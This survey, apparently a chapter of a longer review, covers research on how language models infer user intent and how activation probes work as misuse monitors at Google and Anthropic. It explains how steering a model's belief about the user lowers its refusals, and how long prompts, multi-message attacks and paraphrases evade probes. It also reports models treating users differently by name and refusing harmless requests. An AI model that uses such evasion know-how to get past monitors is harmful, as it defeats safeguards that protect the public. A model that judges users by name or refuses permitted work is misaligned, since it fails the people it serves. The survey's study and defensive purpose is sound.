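This matters less if a company uses the monitor only to decide how its model answers, not whom to report. The company could reasonably have the model withhold the most dangerous details from all three askers, though its answers would then be somewhat less useful to the toxicologist and the novelist.

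## Inferred intent changes refusal: belief self-distillation

A harmfulness reading can't distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner if both send the same question. To test whether a model also estimates who is asking, researchers have to change that estimate while keeping the request fixed and see whether the answer changes.

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues at Google did an early version of this in *Who's asking?* (2024), mostly with the chat model Llama 2 13B. They reworded harmful requests to sound less blunt, because the model refused all of the originals. Then they steered the model toward assuming that the user was, for example, altruistic or selfish. It answered more of the requests when steered toward assuming a good user and fewer when steered toward assuming a bad one. The steering mainly affected requests that were still harmful, not the few that the rewording had made harmless.

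The altered activations were also fed back into the model, which was asked to explain why the user was making the request. Steering away from "selfish" made its explanations more charitable. In one case, it explained a request for misinformation about a current event as an exercise to make readers think critically.

When users described themselves as good people in the prompt, the effect was much smaller than with steering. Of the four good traits, only curiosity significantly raised the share of requests the model answered. The researchers suspect that the model discounts users' claims about their own good character.

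Some current models show a similar pattern. *CyberDualEval* (2026) added a plausible context to cybersecurity tasks, such as a lab assignment or a job on a security team. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of acceptable requests it helped with fell from 53.4% without any context to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the context. GPT-5.6 Terra instead refused fewer risky requests. The other three models hardly changed. The comparison used only 50 tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise.

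Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the traits themselves and built their steering vectors from short statements about each one. Steering toward "altruistic" and steering away from "selfish" had different effects, though the effects should have been about the same. This suggests that the vectors partly captured the form of the training questions. It was therefore unclear whether the model judges users by such traits in ordinary conversations.

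### Learning from the model's own answers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Ali Holmov and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich started from what a model assumes about a user after reading a text. They used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B) and about 58,000 texts. Around 27,000 were real conversations from the WildChat dataset. The other 31,000 were adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, which the researchers added because ordinary chats contain few hostile users.

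Each model answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Five are demographic, such as gender and income. The other eight include the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance for AI errors, style of interaction and emotional state. For example, one question is what best describes the user's intent, with "adversarial" and "harmless" as possible answers.

To reduce the effect of wording and option order, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over at least four versions of each question. If four versions gave "benign" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the model's belief b would be 0.8 for benign and 0.2 for adversarial.

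The next step was to find a small set of numbers that carries these beliefs. The researchers ran two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, without changing the weights of either. The teacher reads the conversation. The student sees only the multiple-choice question, and gets its information about the user through two matrices, A and B:

v = A h

h′ = h_student + B v

Here h, a list of 4,096 numbers, is the teacher's activation at the last token of the conversation. A compresses h into a "user vector" v of 128 numbers, and B expands v back to the original size. Adding the result to the student's activation, h_student, gives h′.

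Training adjusts only A and B, so that the student's answers, b̂, come as close as possible to the beliefs b. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(b‖b̂) = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

The sum runs over the possible answers. If b is (0.8, 0.2) and the student outputs (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The student isn't given the conversation, so all its information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers.

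Training one model to imitate another's outputs is known as distillation, and here the model imitates itself, hence "belief self-distillation".

The compression lost little information. Linear probes on Llama's user vectors predicted its most probable answers with an average F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random vectors. The other two models gave similar results.

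The user vectors also worked better than the full activations for steering. To change a belief from "male" to "female", for example, the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average v and added it through B. Across all the attributes, this changed 78% of Llama's answers to the intended value, compared with 21% for the full activations and 13% for random vectors. The advantage was smaller in Qwen (51%, against 38% and 27%) and OLMo (44%, against 21% and 15%).

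However, steering one attribute in Llama also changed an average of 37% of its answers about the other twelve. A vector labeled "intent" may therefore alter several of the model's other assumptions about the user.

### Four attributes, nearly one direction

The steering directions for four of the attributes were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. These directions run from adversarial to benign intent, from skeptical to trusting of AI, from low to high tolerance for errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the models use this shared axis to classify users and adjust how cautiously to respond.

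These four descriptions mean different things. A nurse who snaps at a chatbot for getting a dose wrong is hostile and has little tolerance for errors, but means no harm. A fraudster may be friendly, patient and happy to trust whatever the model writes. A suicidal teenager may also be polite and trusting. If one axis covers all four attributes, a reading on it looks more like general suspicion of the user than a finding that the user is dangerous. It doesn't distinguish an attacker from an annoyed customer or indicate who might get hurt.

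The models may still represent finer distinctions elsewhere. A difference between two averages captures only how the groups differ overall, and the remaining 9% dissimilarity could matter in particular cases.

The mix of training texts could also have produced some of the alignment. Let W be the average user vector for the WildChat conversations and J the average for the adversarial prompts. Suppose that adversarial prompts make up 90% of the texts where the model calls the user adversarial, and 30% of those where it calls the user benign. If we ignore variation within each collection, the intent direction is

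(0.7 W + 0.3 J) − (0.1 W + 0.9 J) = 0.6 (W − J)

Suppose the corresponding shares for "skeptical" and "trusting" are 80% and 40%. The trust direction is then 0.4 (W − J), which is parallel to the intent direction even though the attributes differ. These percentages are invented, but any attribute that differs between the two collections would be affected. Holmov and colleagues could check this by computing the directions from WildChat alone, but they don't report doing so.

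### Changing the user while the request stays the same

The researchers used only Llama to test whether the axis matters for refusals, with the intent direction standing for all four. They first measured where 390 prompts from a published set of forbidden questions fell along the intent direction. A prompt's position alone predicted whether the model would refuse it, with an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 88%.

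That result is hard to interpret because the questions differed. With no earlier conversation, the question is almost the only evidence the model has about the user, so a more harmful question should make the user look worse. The position on the axis might therefore reflect only how harmful the question was. The researchers did not compare their prediction with a text baseline or a harmfulness probe.

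The steering experiment avoids this problem by keeping each request the same. The researchers steered Llama's estimate of the user's intent toward benign and counted how often the model refused prompts from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Change to the activations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Intent, from adversarial to benign | 62% |
| Gender, from female to male | 87% |
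| Random vectors (average of three) | 87% |

The two controls show that almost any disturbance of this size lowers refusal by about 11 points. Intervening on the intent direction lowered it by another 25. Since the wording of the requests was identical, the difference must come from the change to the activations. This is causal evidence that refusal depends on the direction. It's also the most direct evidence so far that a model represents a user, and not only a request, as adversarial, because the direction comes from the model's answers about the user.

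Even with the estimate pushed toward benign, Llama still refused most of the requests, and Holmov and colleagues conclude that its refusals depend on both the request and the user. They also rated how specific the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. The intent direction raised the average from 1.86 to 3.30, but random vectors raised it to 2.66, so this measure is weaker evidence that intent plays a special role.

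The intent direction may not represent an estimate of the user. During training, the model may have answered "adversarial" mainly because a prompt asked for something harmful. The direction could then overlap heavily with the harmfulness directions that Zhao and colleagues studied, and steering toward "benign" would make the request seem safer to the model without making the user seem safer.

The gender control can't rule this out, because gender has little to do with harm. A better test would be to ask the model whether each prompt could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did by appending the question to each request. If the model still answered yes after the steering but refused less often, its estimate of the user would have changed but its judgment of the request would not. Holmov and colleagues did not run this test.

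They also report steering only toward benign intent in the refusal experiment. Steering toward malicious intent would show whether suspicion alone makes a model refuse harmless requests, which is the problem a crime novelist faces when a model mistakes them for a poisoner. *TrustMI* (2026) both raises and lowers a related quality, how much an assistant trusts its user. It includes matched harmless tasks and tests of general ability, which help to distinguish a loss of trust from damage to the model.

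Exploiting the effect requires access to the model's activations and a matrix B trained for that model. Holmov and colleagues point out that someone with this access could already use stronger attacks, such as retraining the model. They see the result as a reason to build safeguards that depend less on an estimate that others can edit.

### Whether refusal should depend on the user

Ghandeharioun and colleagues consider it a problem that refusal varies with the user, insofar as the decision about a dangerous request shouldn't depend on who is asking. This seems right for instructions that would be equally dangerous whoever had them, since the model can't verify users' claims about themselves and a published answer can reach other people.

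Ignoring evidence of a user's intent seems wrong when the harm of a request depends almost entirely on its purpose. A man who asks for a woman's new address may be an old friend or a stalker, and a model that ignores everything he has written about her will treat both the same. But intent is easy to confuse with character. A threat in an earlier message is good evidence about this request, while rudeness to the chatbot is not, and an axis that combines hostility, distrust and malice would count both.

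### The default user and the missing right answer

All the labels in this study come from the models, so a good score means that a probe can predict Llama's answers about a user, not the user's intentions. The revealed beliefs in Transluce's study had the same limitation, but Choi and colleagues could compare some of them with participants' self-reported gender. Holmov and colleagues did not compare the labels with users' real intentions, and they discarded the annotations that came with the texts.

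The models answered more consistently about intent than about any of the other 12 attributes, with 92% to 95% agreement between different versions of the question, though this doesn't show that the answers were accurate.

Multiple choice can also produce a belief where the model had none, because the intent question has no "can't tell" option. When the choice was between "school" and "university", Llama picked "university" for 94% of the texts, which may reflect its usual guess more than evidence in each text.

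The user vectors support the idea that the model has a usual guess about its user. They all lie close to their average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.92, and Holmov and colleagues interpret this average as the model's default user. In all three models, probes classified the default user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Their confidence was high only for "benign", at 0.98.

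The researchers think WildChat shaped this default. The default user is clearly benign, which is a little puzzling because more than half of the texts were adversarial prompts. Perhaps the models represented many of those prompts as written in good faith. The default depends on which texts were averaged, so it shouldn't be taken as how a model represents the user before it has read anything.

The three models also arrange users in similar ways around their defaults. Their similarity averaged 0.75 on CKA, a measure where 1 means the same arrangement, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. A rotation fitted to map one model's user vectors onto another's also carried over some beliefs about the user. In conversations where the two models' beliefs differed, the second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vector 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

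This agreement could help someone adapt a monitor from one model to another, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are true, since models trained on similar text can learn the same stereotypes. Holmov and colleagues warn that the beliefs may be wrong or stereotyped, and that nobody should use the vectors to make decisions about individuals.

### Probes that need the user to say it

Holmov and colleagues also tested the more common approach of training probes on text in which users state their attributes. Following Neplenbroek and colleagues, they put a sentence about the user before an ordinary task, such as "I don't have much money" before a question about tax returns. They built 15,000 such examples covering every attribute, trained probes on them, and applied the probes to the WildChat and WildJailbreak texts. The table gives average F1 scores, where guessing would score about 0.34.

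| Model | Trained on stated cues, tested on stated cues | Trained on stated cues, tested on natural texts | Trained on the model's beliefs, tested on natural texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Probes trained on stated cues were thus nearly perfect on similar examples but only slightly better than guessing on natural ones. Performance dropped less when probes trained on the models' beliefs were tested on stated cues, where they scored 0.72 in Llama, 0.58 in Qwen and 0.65 in OLMo.

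The near-perfect scores were easy to get because each value of an attribute had only four phrasings. The test held back some of the tasks but none of the phrasings, so the probes could succeed by recognizing a few fixed sentences. The comparison on natural texts also favors the probes trained on beliefs, because the labels on those texts, like the labels in those probes' training data, are a model's multiple-choice answers about the user. When the model's answer is wrong, a probe that classifies the user correctly loses points. Still, a fall from 0.99 to 0.43 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to train a detector on users who announce their plans.

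Models' answers also depend on how a user's identity is conveyed. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations, and collected over ten million responses from seven models. Average responses were strongly correlated across the six methods, but the differences between groups were not consistent. On one yes-or-no health question, Gemma 3 27B answered "no" to users of every gender when the prompt stated their gender, "yes" to all of them when the only clue was an earlier conversation, and "yes" only to men when the clue was a name. More explicit cues generally led to larger biases, so experiments that rely on them may exaggerate how differently models treat real users.

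Experiments with cues can still detect something real. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared conversations with and without subtle demographic cues in five models. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with coefficients of up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. The models evidently used the cues they were given, but a probe fitted to one kind of cue may not work for users who reveal themselves in another way.

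### Suspicion that depends on a name

If a measure of a model's suspicion reflects danger, it should change with evidence about the user's intent. Two recent studies found that models' caution also changes with facts that have little to do with intent. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two open models short writing tasks taken from Wikipedia text and varied only how the user came across. The models refused more often when users said they were Black.

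The user-awareness study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce (August 2026) went down to individual people. The researchers gave Claude a name, an email address and a short professional background for each of 280 users, in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the well-known ones
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes
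- ordinary Americans, also invented, who served as the baseline

Each user gave Claude the same tasks, about 100 of each of four kinds. In the first three kinds, Claude predicted its own behavior in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, or graded an answer. The fourth kind was borderline requests, such as asking how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. A second model judged each reply without seeing who the user was. It recorded whether Claude refused, whether it gave real help, and whether it was suspicious. "Suspicious" meant withholding the benefit of the doubt, for example by questioning the user's motives or demanding a justification before helping. Any refusal also counted as suspicious, so the measure includes some caution about the request itself.

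On average, Claude Sonnet 5 refused well-known AI people about as often as anyone else, but its suspicion varied from person to person. For the same requests, it was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 7.3 percentage points less often than the baseline and gave her substantive help 8.1 points more often. It was suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often than the baseline and gave her substantive help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these differences reflect what the model learned about a name from its training data, not the person's conduct or trustworthiness.

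Some of the variation between users is sampling error. With 100 requests per user, that error was about 2.8 points in the suspicion rate, too small to explain a 14-point difference. After Zhong and colleagues subtracted it, the standard deviation between users was still about 3.7 points among the well-known people in AI, compared with 1.0 among ordinary Americans.

But the result may be specific to Claude. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, they found no significant differences in suspicion between individuals. They also compared 24 models, but only on grading and on predicting their own behavior. Most gave lower grades and expressed less confidence when the user was Askell.

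Claude rarely mentioned the user in its written reasoning. Zhong and colleagues checked 14,066 trials, concentrating on the users with the most extreme results, and found a mention in 118 (0.84%). The rate is low partly because Claude seldom reasons before answering. For ordinary users, it did so on only 19% of the borderline requests. The researchers also saw only summaries of the reasoning, which may be incomplete.

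But the reasoning doesn't seem to drive the effect. With reasoning switched off in the self-prediction task, the average drop in confidence for well-known AI people kept at least 80% of its size. The drop shrank by more than half for some users who instead stated a job, such as testing Claude for misbehavior. When reasoning was on, Claude's reasoning referred to who these users were in 25% of responses.

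Most newer models also mention the user less often in their reasoning. In the comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Monitoring only the written reasoning would therefore miss most of these shifts. Reading the activations might catch them, but Zhong and colleagues examined only what the models wrote, so we don't know whether Claude's suspicion depends on a direction like the one in Llama.

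## Probes in deployed misuse monitors: Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic already use probes in their products, but for a narrower purpose than judging users. Google uses them to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic uses them to detect exchanges that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The main reason to use a probe is cost. A company could have a second language model read every conversation, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this might double the cost of running a chat model if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the chat model has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the difference for Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe that reads all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version,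 with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs one multiplication and one addition for each number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### How a long prompt hides a short attack

Kramár and colleagues built their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash using activations from one layer in the middle of the model. Cybersecurity experts chose and labeled short attack prompts, such as "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" (a way of breaking into databases), and harmless prompts that look similar, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

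Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several codebases. The researchers trained their probes almost entirely on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests surrounded by large amounts of ordinary code. The simplest linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.7% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts.

A small example shows why. Suppose a probe gives each token a score before the sigmoid, and the monitor flags a prompt if the combined score is above zero. One prompt contains a dangerous passage, and the other is harmless but contains one odd word:

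- Dangerous passage: −2, −2, −2, 2, 3, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2
- One odd word: −2, −2, −2, −2, 3, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2

The three tokens of the dangerous passage average 2.3, but the whole prompt averages −0.7, so the monitor doesn't flag the passage. With 997 harmless tokens around the passage instead of seven, the average would be −1.99.

Taking the highest score instead of the average gives 3 for both prompts. The monitor then catches the attack but also flags the harmless prompt, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain an odd word. A compromise is to average the scores within a short window, slide the window along the prompt and keep the highest average. With a window of three tokens, the dangerous passage scores 2.3 and the odd word −0.3, so the monitor classifies both prompts correctly.

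Another option is a moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. Starting from zero, it peaks at 1.8 for the dangerous passage and 0.6 for the odd word. The table compares these toy scores with the error rates that Kramár and colleagues measured on long prompts.

| Method | Toy score: dangerous passage | Toy score: one odd word | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
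|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | −0.7 | −1.5 | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single token | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average in a window | 2.3 | −0.3 | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The real probes in the last two rows are more complicated than the toy versions. The one that takes the highest token, which the researchers call MultiMax, first passes each activation through a small neural network and then computes

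score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the network's output for token j, and each vₕ is a list of weights that can respond to a different sign of an attack. The probe takes the highest token score for each list and adds up these scores. A larger version with 20 lists flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The windowed probe takes a weighted average over ten tokens at a time, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant.

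Training on long prompts also reduced the share of long attacks that one averaging design missed, from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The windowed probe performed almost as well after training only on short prompts and a few conversations.

### Error rates and uncertain cases

To set the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted error:

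weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They were therefore willing to miss ten more attacks in every hundred to avoid one more false alarm in every hundred ordinary prompts. This makes sense for a product whose users are nearly all harmless, but a monitor with such a threshold will miss some attacks by design.

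The researchers chose the windowed probe for further experiments and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same prompts plus instructions for spotting attacks.

| Test set | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
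| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash did but missed more attacks that were disguised or spread over several messages.

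The multi-message attacks come closest to testing whether the probe can detect a user's intent, because they begin innocently and become malicious later. The probe missed about a quarter of them. Its training data included only 41 such conversations, so more examples might help. But a language model generated the conversations, so they don't reflect any real person's intentions.

A company can also combine the two methods in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, and some cascades beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. All these error rates come from test sets, so Google's deployed probes may perform differently on live traffic.

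### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Anthropic had already built Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that monitor prompts and replies. Anthropic trains them on examples that Claude writes according to a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation increased the computation required by 23.7%.

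In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether probes could do this work with less computation (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They trained the probes on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. A probe that used a moving average did much better, performing about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the chat model.

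They also tried a probe that read the activation after an added question about whether the conversation contained harmful biological information. The dashboard study's reading probes used a similar method. The added-question probe did about as well as the moving average but needed more compute, because the chat model had to process the extra question.

Like Google's researchers, they then used a cheap detector to decide what an expensive one should read. The cost of such a system is

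total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes to the second. If the first stage costs 0.1% as much as the chat model, the second costs the same as the chat model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1% of the chat model's cost. In the experiments, the best two-stage systems cut monitoring costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The researchers used illustrative cost figures because the true ones are confidential. They also warned that nobody had yet tried to defeat these probes directly.

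The 2026 system monitors whole exchanges, since a reply may look harmless to a classifier that can't see the request. A linear probe follows each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

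For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the reply would continue.

The researchers ran this system on real traffic in December 2025 to measure what it would refuse. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Since the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe passes on, a high probe score alone is weak evidence about the exchange and even weaker evidence about the user.

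| System | Relative computing cost | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Adding the probe cut the two-stage system's compute to about an eighth of what it had been, and to less than a fortieth of what the single exchange classifier uses. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the original system's published rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the previous-generation system in this comparison, which refused 0.073%. The two-stage system without the probe and the single exchange classifier both refused less than the final system.

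Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. False refusals therefore made up at most 0.05% of queries, and some refusals were presumably justified. The precision is unknown because the published figures don't include how many refused exchanges were dangerous.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the saving. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

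### What the exchange labels teach a probe

The labels for Anthropic's probe describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token, which makes training difficult. For example, two exchanges might begin with the same chemistry homework before one turns to making a weapon. If training treats every token alike, the shared beginning is labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe toward a score of 0.5 on ordinary homework.

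To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over the last 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in training:

weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favors high scores. If an exchange has averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3, and τ is 1, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. Training therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring part of the exchange, and the probe can give the homework a low score without penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid such false alarms.

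The probe classifies the text so far and updates that classification as the text continues. It can label the same user's messages harmless at one point and harmful a few hundred tokens later, even if no representation of the user has changed.

Anthropic compares the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions" and describes activation patterns that reflect something like "this seems harmful" before Claude has formed a response. The evidence supports a more modest claim, because the probe was trained on labels from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4. The probe was almost as accurate as the Haiku classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a sign of the problem with specialist vocabulary that the next section examines.

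Still, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores on attack attempts were also less closely correlated, so the two tended to make different mistakes, which makes the probe more useful as a second check.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader category than misuse. They call an interaction high-stakes if its text indicates that it could lead to significant harm. This includes a request for medical advice and a complaint about safety at a construction site, both from users who mean no harm.

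GPT-4o wrote the training data by making up situations and then writing messages for them in different tones, lengths and languages. Its first attempts relied too heavily on words such as "minor" that gave away the stakes, so the researchers used a word-counting classifier to find and remove those examples. They also dropped examples when GPT-4o was unsure of the stakes or rated them as middling.

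They tested the probes on six other collections of text, covering conversations with AI assistants, software tool use, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, mental health and attempts to get harmful answers. Most of the texts came from people. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91, about as good as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the text, and used around a millionth of the compute. Larger models did better when the researchers prompted them to judge the stakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is accurate enough to be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter with a higher false-positive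 rate.

The probes improved when the researchers added as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used. With more examples, they outperformed the best prompted model. The language models did not get the same extra training, so this comparison favors the probes. The probes also made crude mistakes. One classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but its classification changed when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

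### Whether a good reader would miss anything

McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether activations reveal anything important that a monitor reading the text would miss. Their test could hardly show this, because GPT-4o chose the labels that counted as correct by reading the text. If a probe had detected a danger that GPT-4o overlooked, the test would have counted it as an error. People who checked some of the labels largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they were reading the same text.

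Adding a probe improved most of the language-model monitors, including some that performed worse than the probe when each was used alone. But it did not improve the best performance of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's probe improved the Haiku classifier, but Haiku is a small model. These results are indirect evidence that a probe may help a weak model only with cases that a strong model would catch anyway.

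This would fit the data processing inequality, which implies that a sufficiently good reader with the same input could in principle learn as much about the user as any probe. The probe may still use far less compute, which is the only advantage a monitor for dangerous requests needs. It may also reveal what the chat model itself assumes about the user, which another reader would have to guess. None of these studies tested whether it does, and a claim that the chat model recognized a dangerous user depends on it.

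### From an exchange to a user

All these systems classify text. Google labels prompts and conversations, Anthropic labels exchanges, and McKenzie and colleagues label interactions. Two people who send the same prompt, such as the toxicologist and the poisoner, therefore get the same score.

The probes also retain no information about a user from one conversation to the next. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool of the same name for running probes on live models. The tool starts a fresh copy of each probe for every request, and the copies share no information. This prevents one user's data from affecting another's result, but anyone who wants to judge a user over time has to build a separate system.

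Such a system would need a way to tell that several conversations come from the same person, a stored record of the conversations or their scores, and a rule for combining the scores. Choosing the rule raises the same problem as combining tokens. An average over a year of conversations could hide a single serious one, while a rule that marks anyone with at least one flag would punish frequent users. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent. A harmless user with 1,000 conversations then has a chance of

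1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

of getting at least one flag. In reality the errors would not be independent, because a chemist or a security researcher keeps returning to the subjects that cause them. Such a user could collect many false flags, and a rule that looks for repeated flags would make this worse.

The system would also need examples of people whose intentions or later actions are known, because labels on prompts can't show whether a person's score is correct. The studies by Google, Anthropic, and McKenzie and colleagues contain no such examples.

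Anthropic relies on other information when deciding whom to trust. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, security professionals can apply for access to Claude with fewer blocks on cybersecurity work. Applicants submit details for identity verification, describe their work and attest to their security controls. Organizations can apply for three levels of access, but individuals can apply only for the lowest. Anthropic considers whom the work is for and whether others could gain control of the access, which it can later restrict or withdraw.

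The program normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse and identify bad actors. It also requires human review of automated flags by default. The probe or classifier can flag an exchange for review, but judging the customer depends on records and checks outside the model's activations.

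## When probes read the wording: paraphrases, typos and specialist vocabulary

Probes for harmful prompts often do very well in tests. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained small classifiers on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and reached an F1 of 99% on one collection of prompts and 83% to 84% on two others. But each test used prompts from the same collection as the training data. Real users phrase things in unfamiliar ways, and companies keep changing their models. A probe that passes its tests can fail in use for four main reasons:

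- Labels confounded with wording: the harmful and harmless training examples differ in style as well as content, so the probe can learn the style.
- Distribution shift: users write messages unlike those in the training data.
- Scoring that rewards single words: a few alarming terms outweigh the rest of a harmless conversation.
- Retraining of the underlying model: the activations change, but the probe and its threshold stay the same.

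These causes often occur together. A probe that has learned style will look fine until it meets a new style.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last token's activation in the last layer and learned to tell whether a prompt came from one collection of harmful prompts or from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections. The researchers then tested the probes on collections they had not seen. The table shows the accuracy of four of the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, one of the harmful collections.

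| Model | Familiar collections | New harmless prompts (Dolly) | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

A rule that labeled every prompt harmless would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two, so these probes were barely better than no monitor. Probes on larger models did no better. Probes trained on a different collection of harmful prompts did better but caught only 10.5% to 43.4% of the new harmful prompts.

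A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar collections. So, as in the dashboard study, the probes' high scores didn't show that they had found anything beyond the wording.

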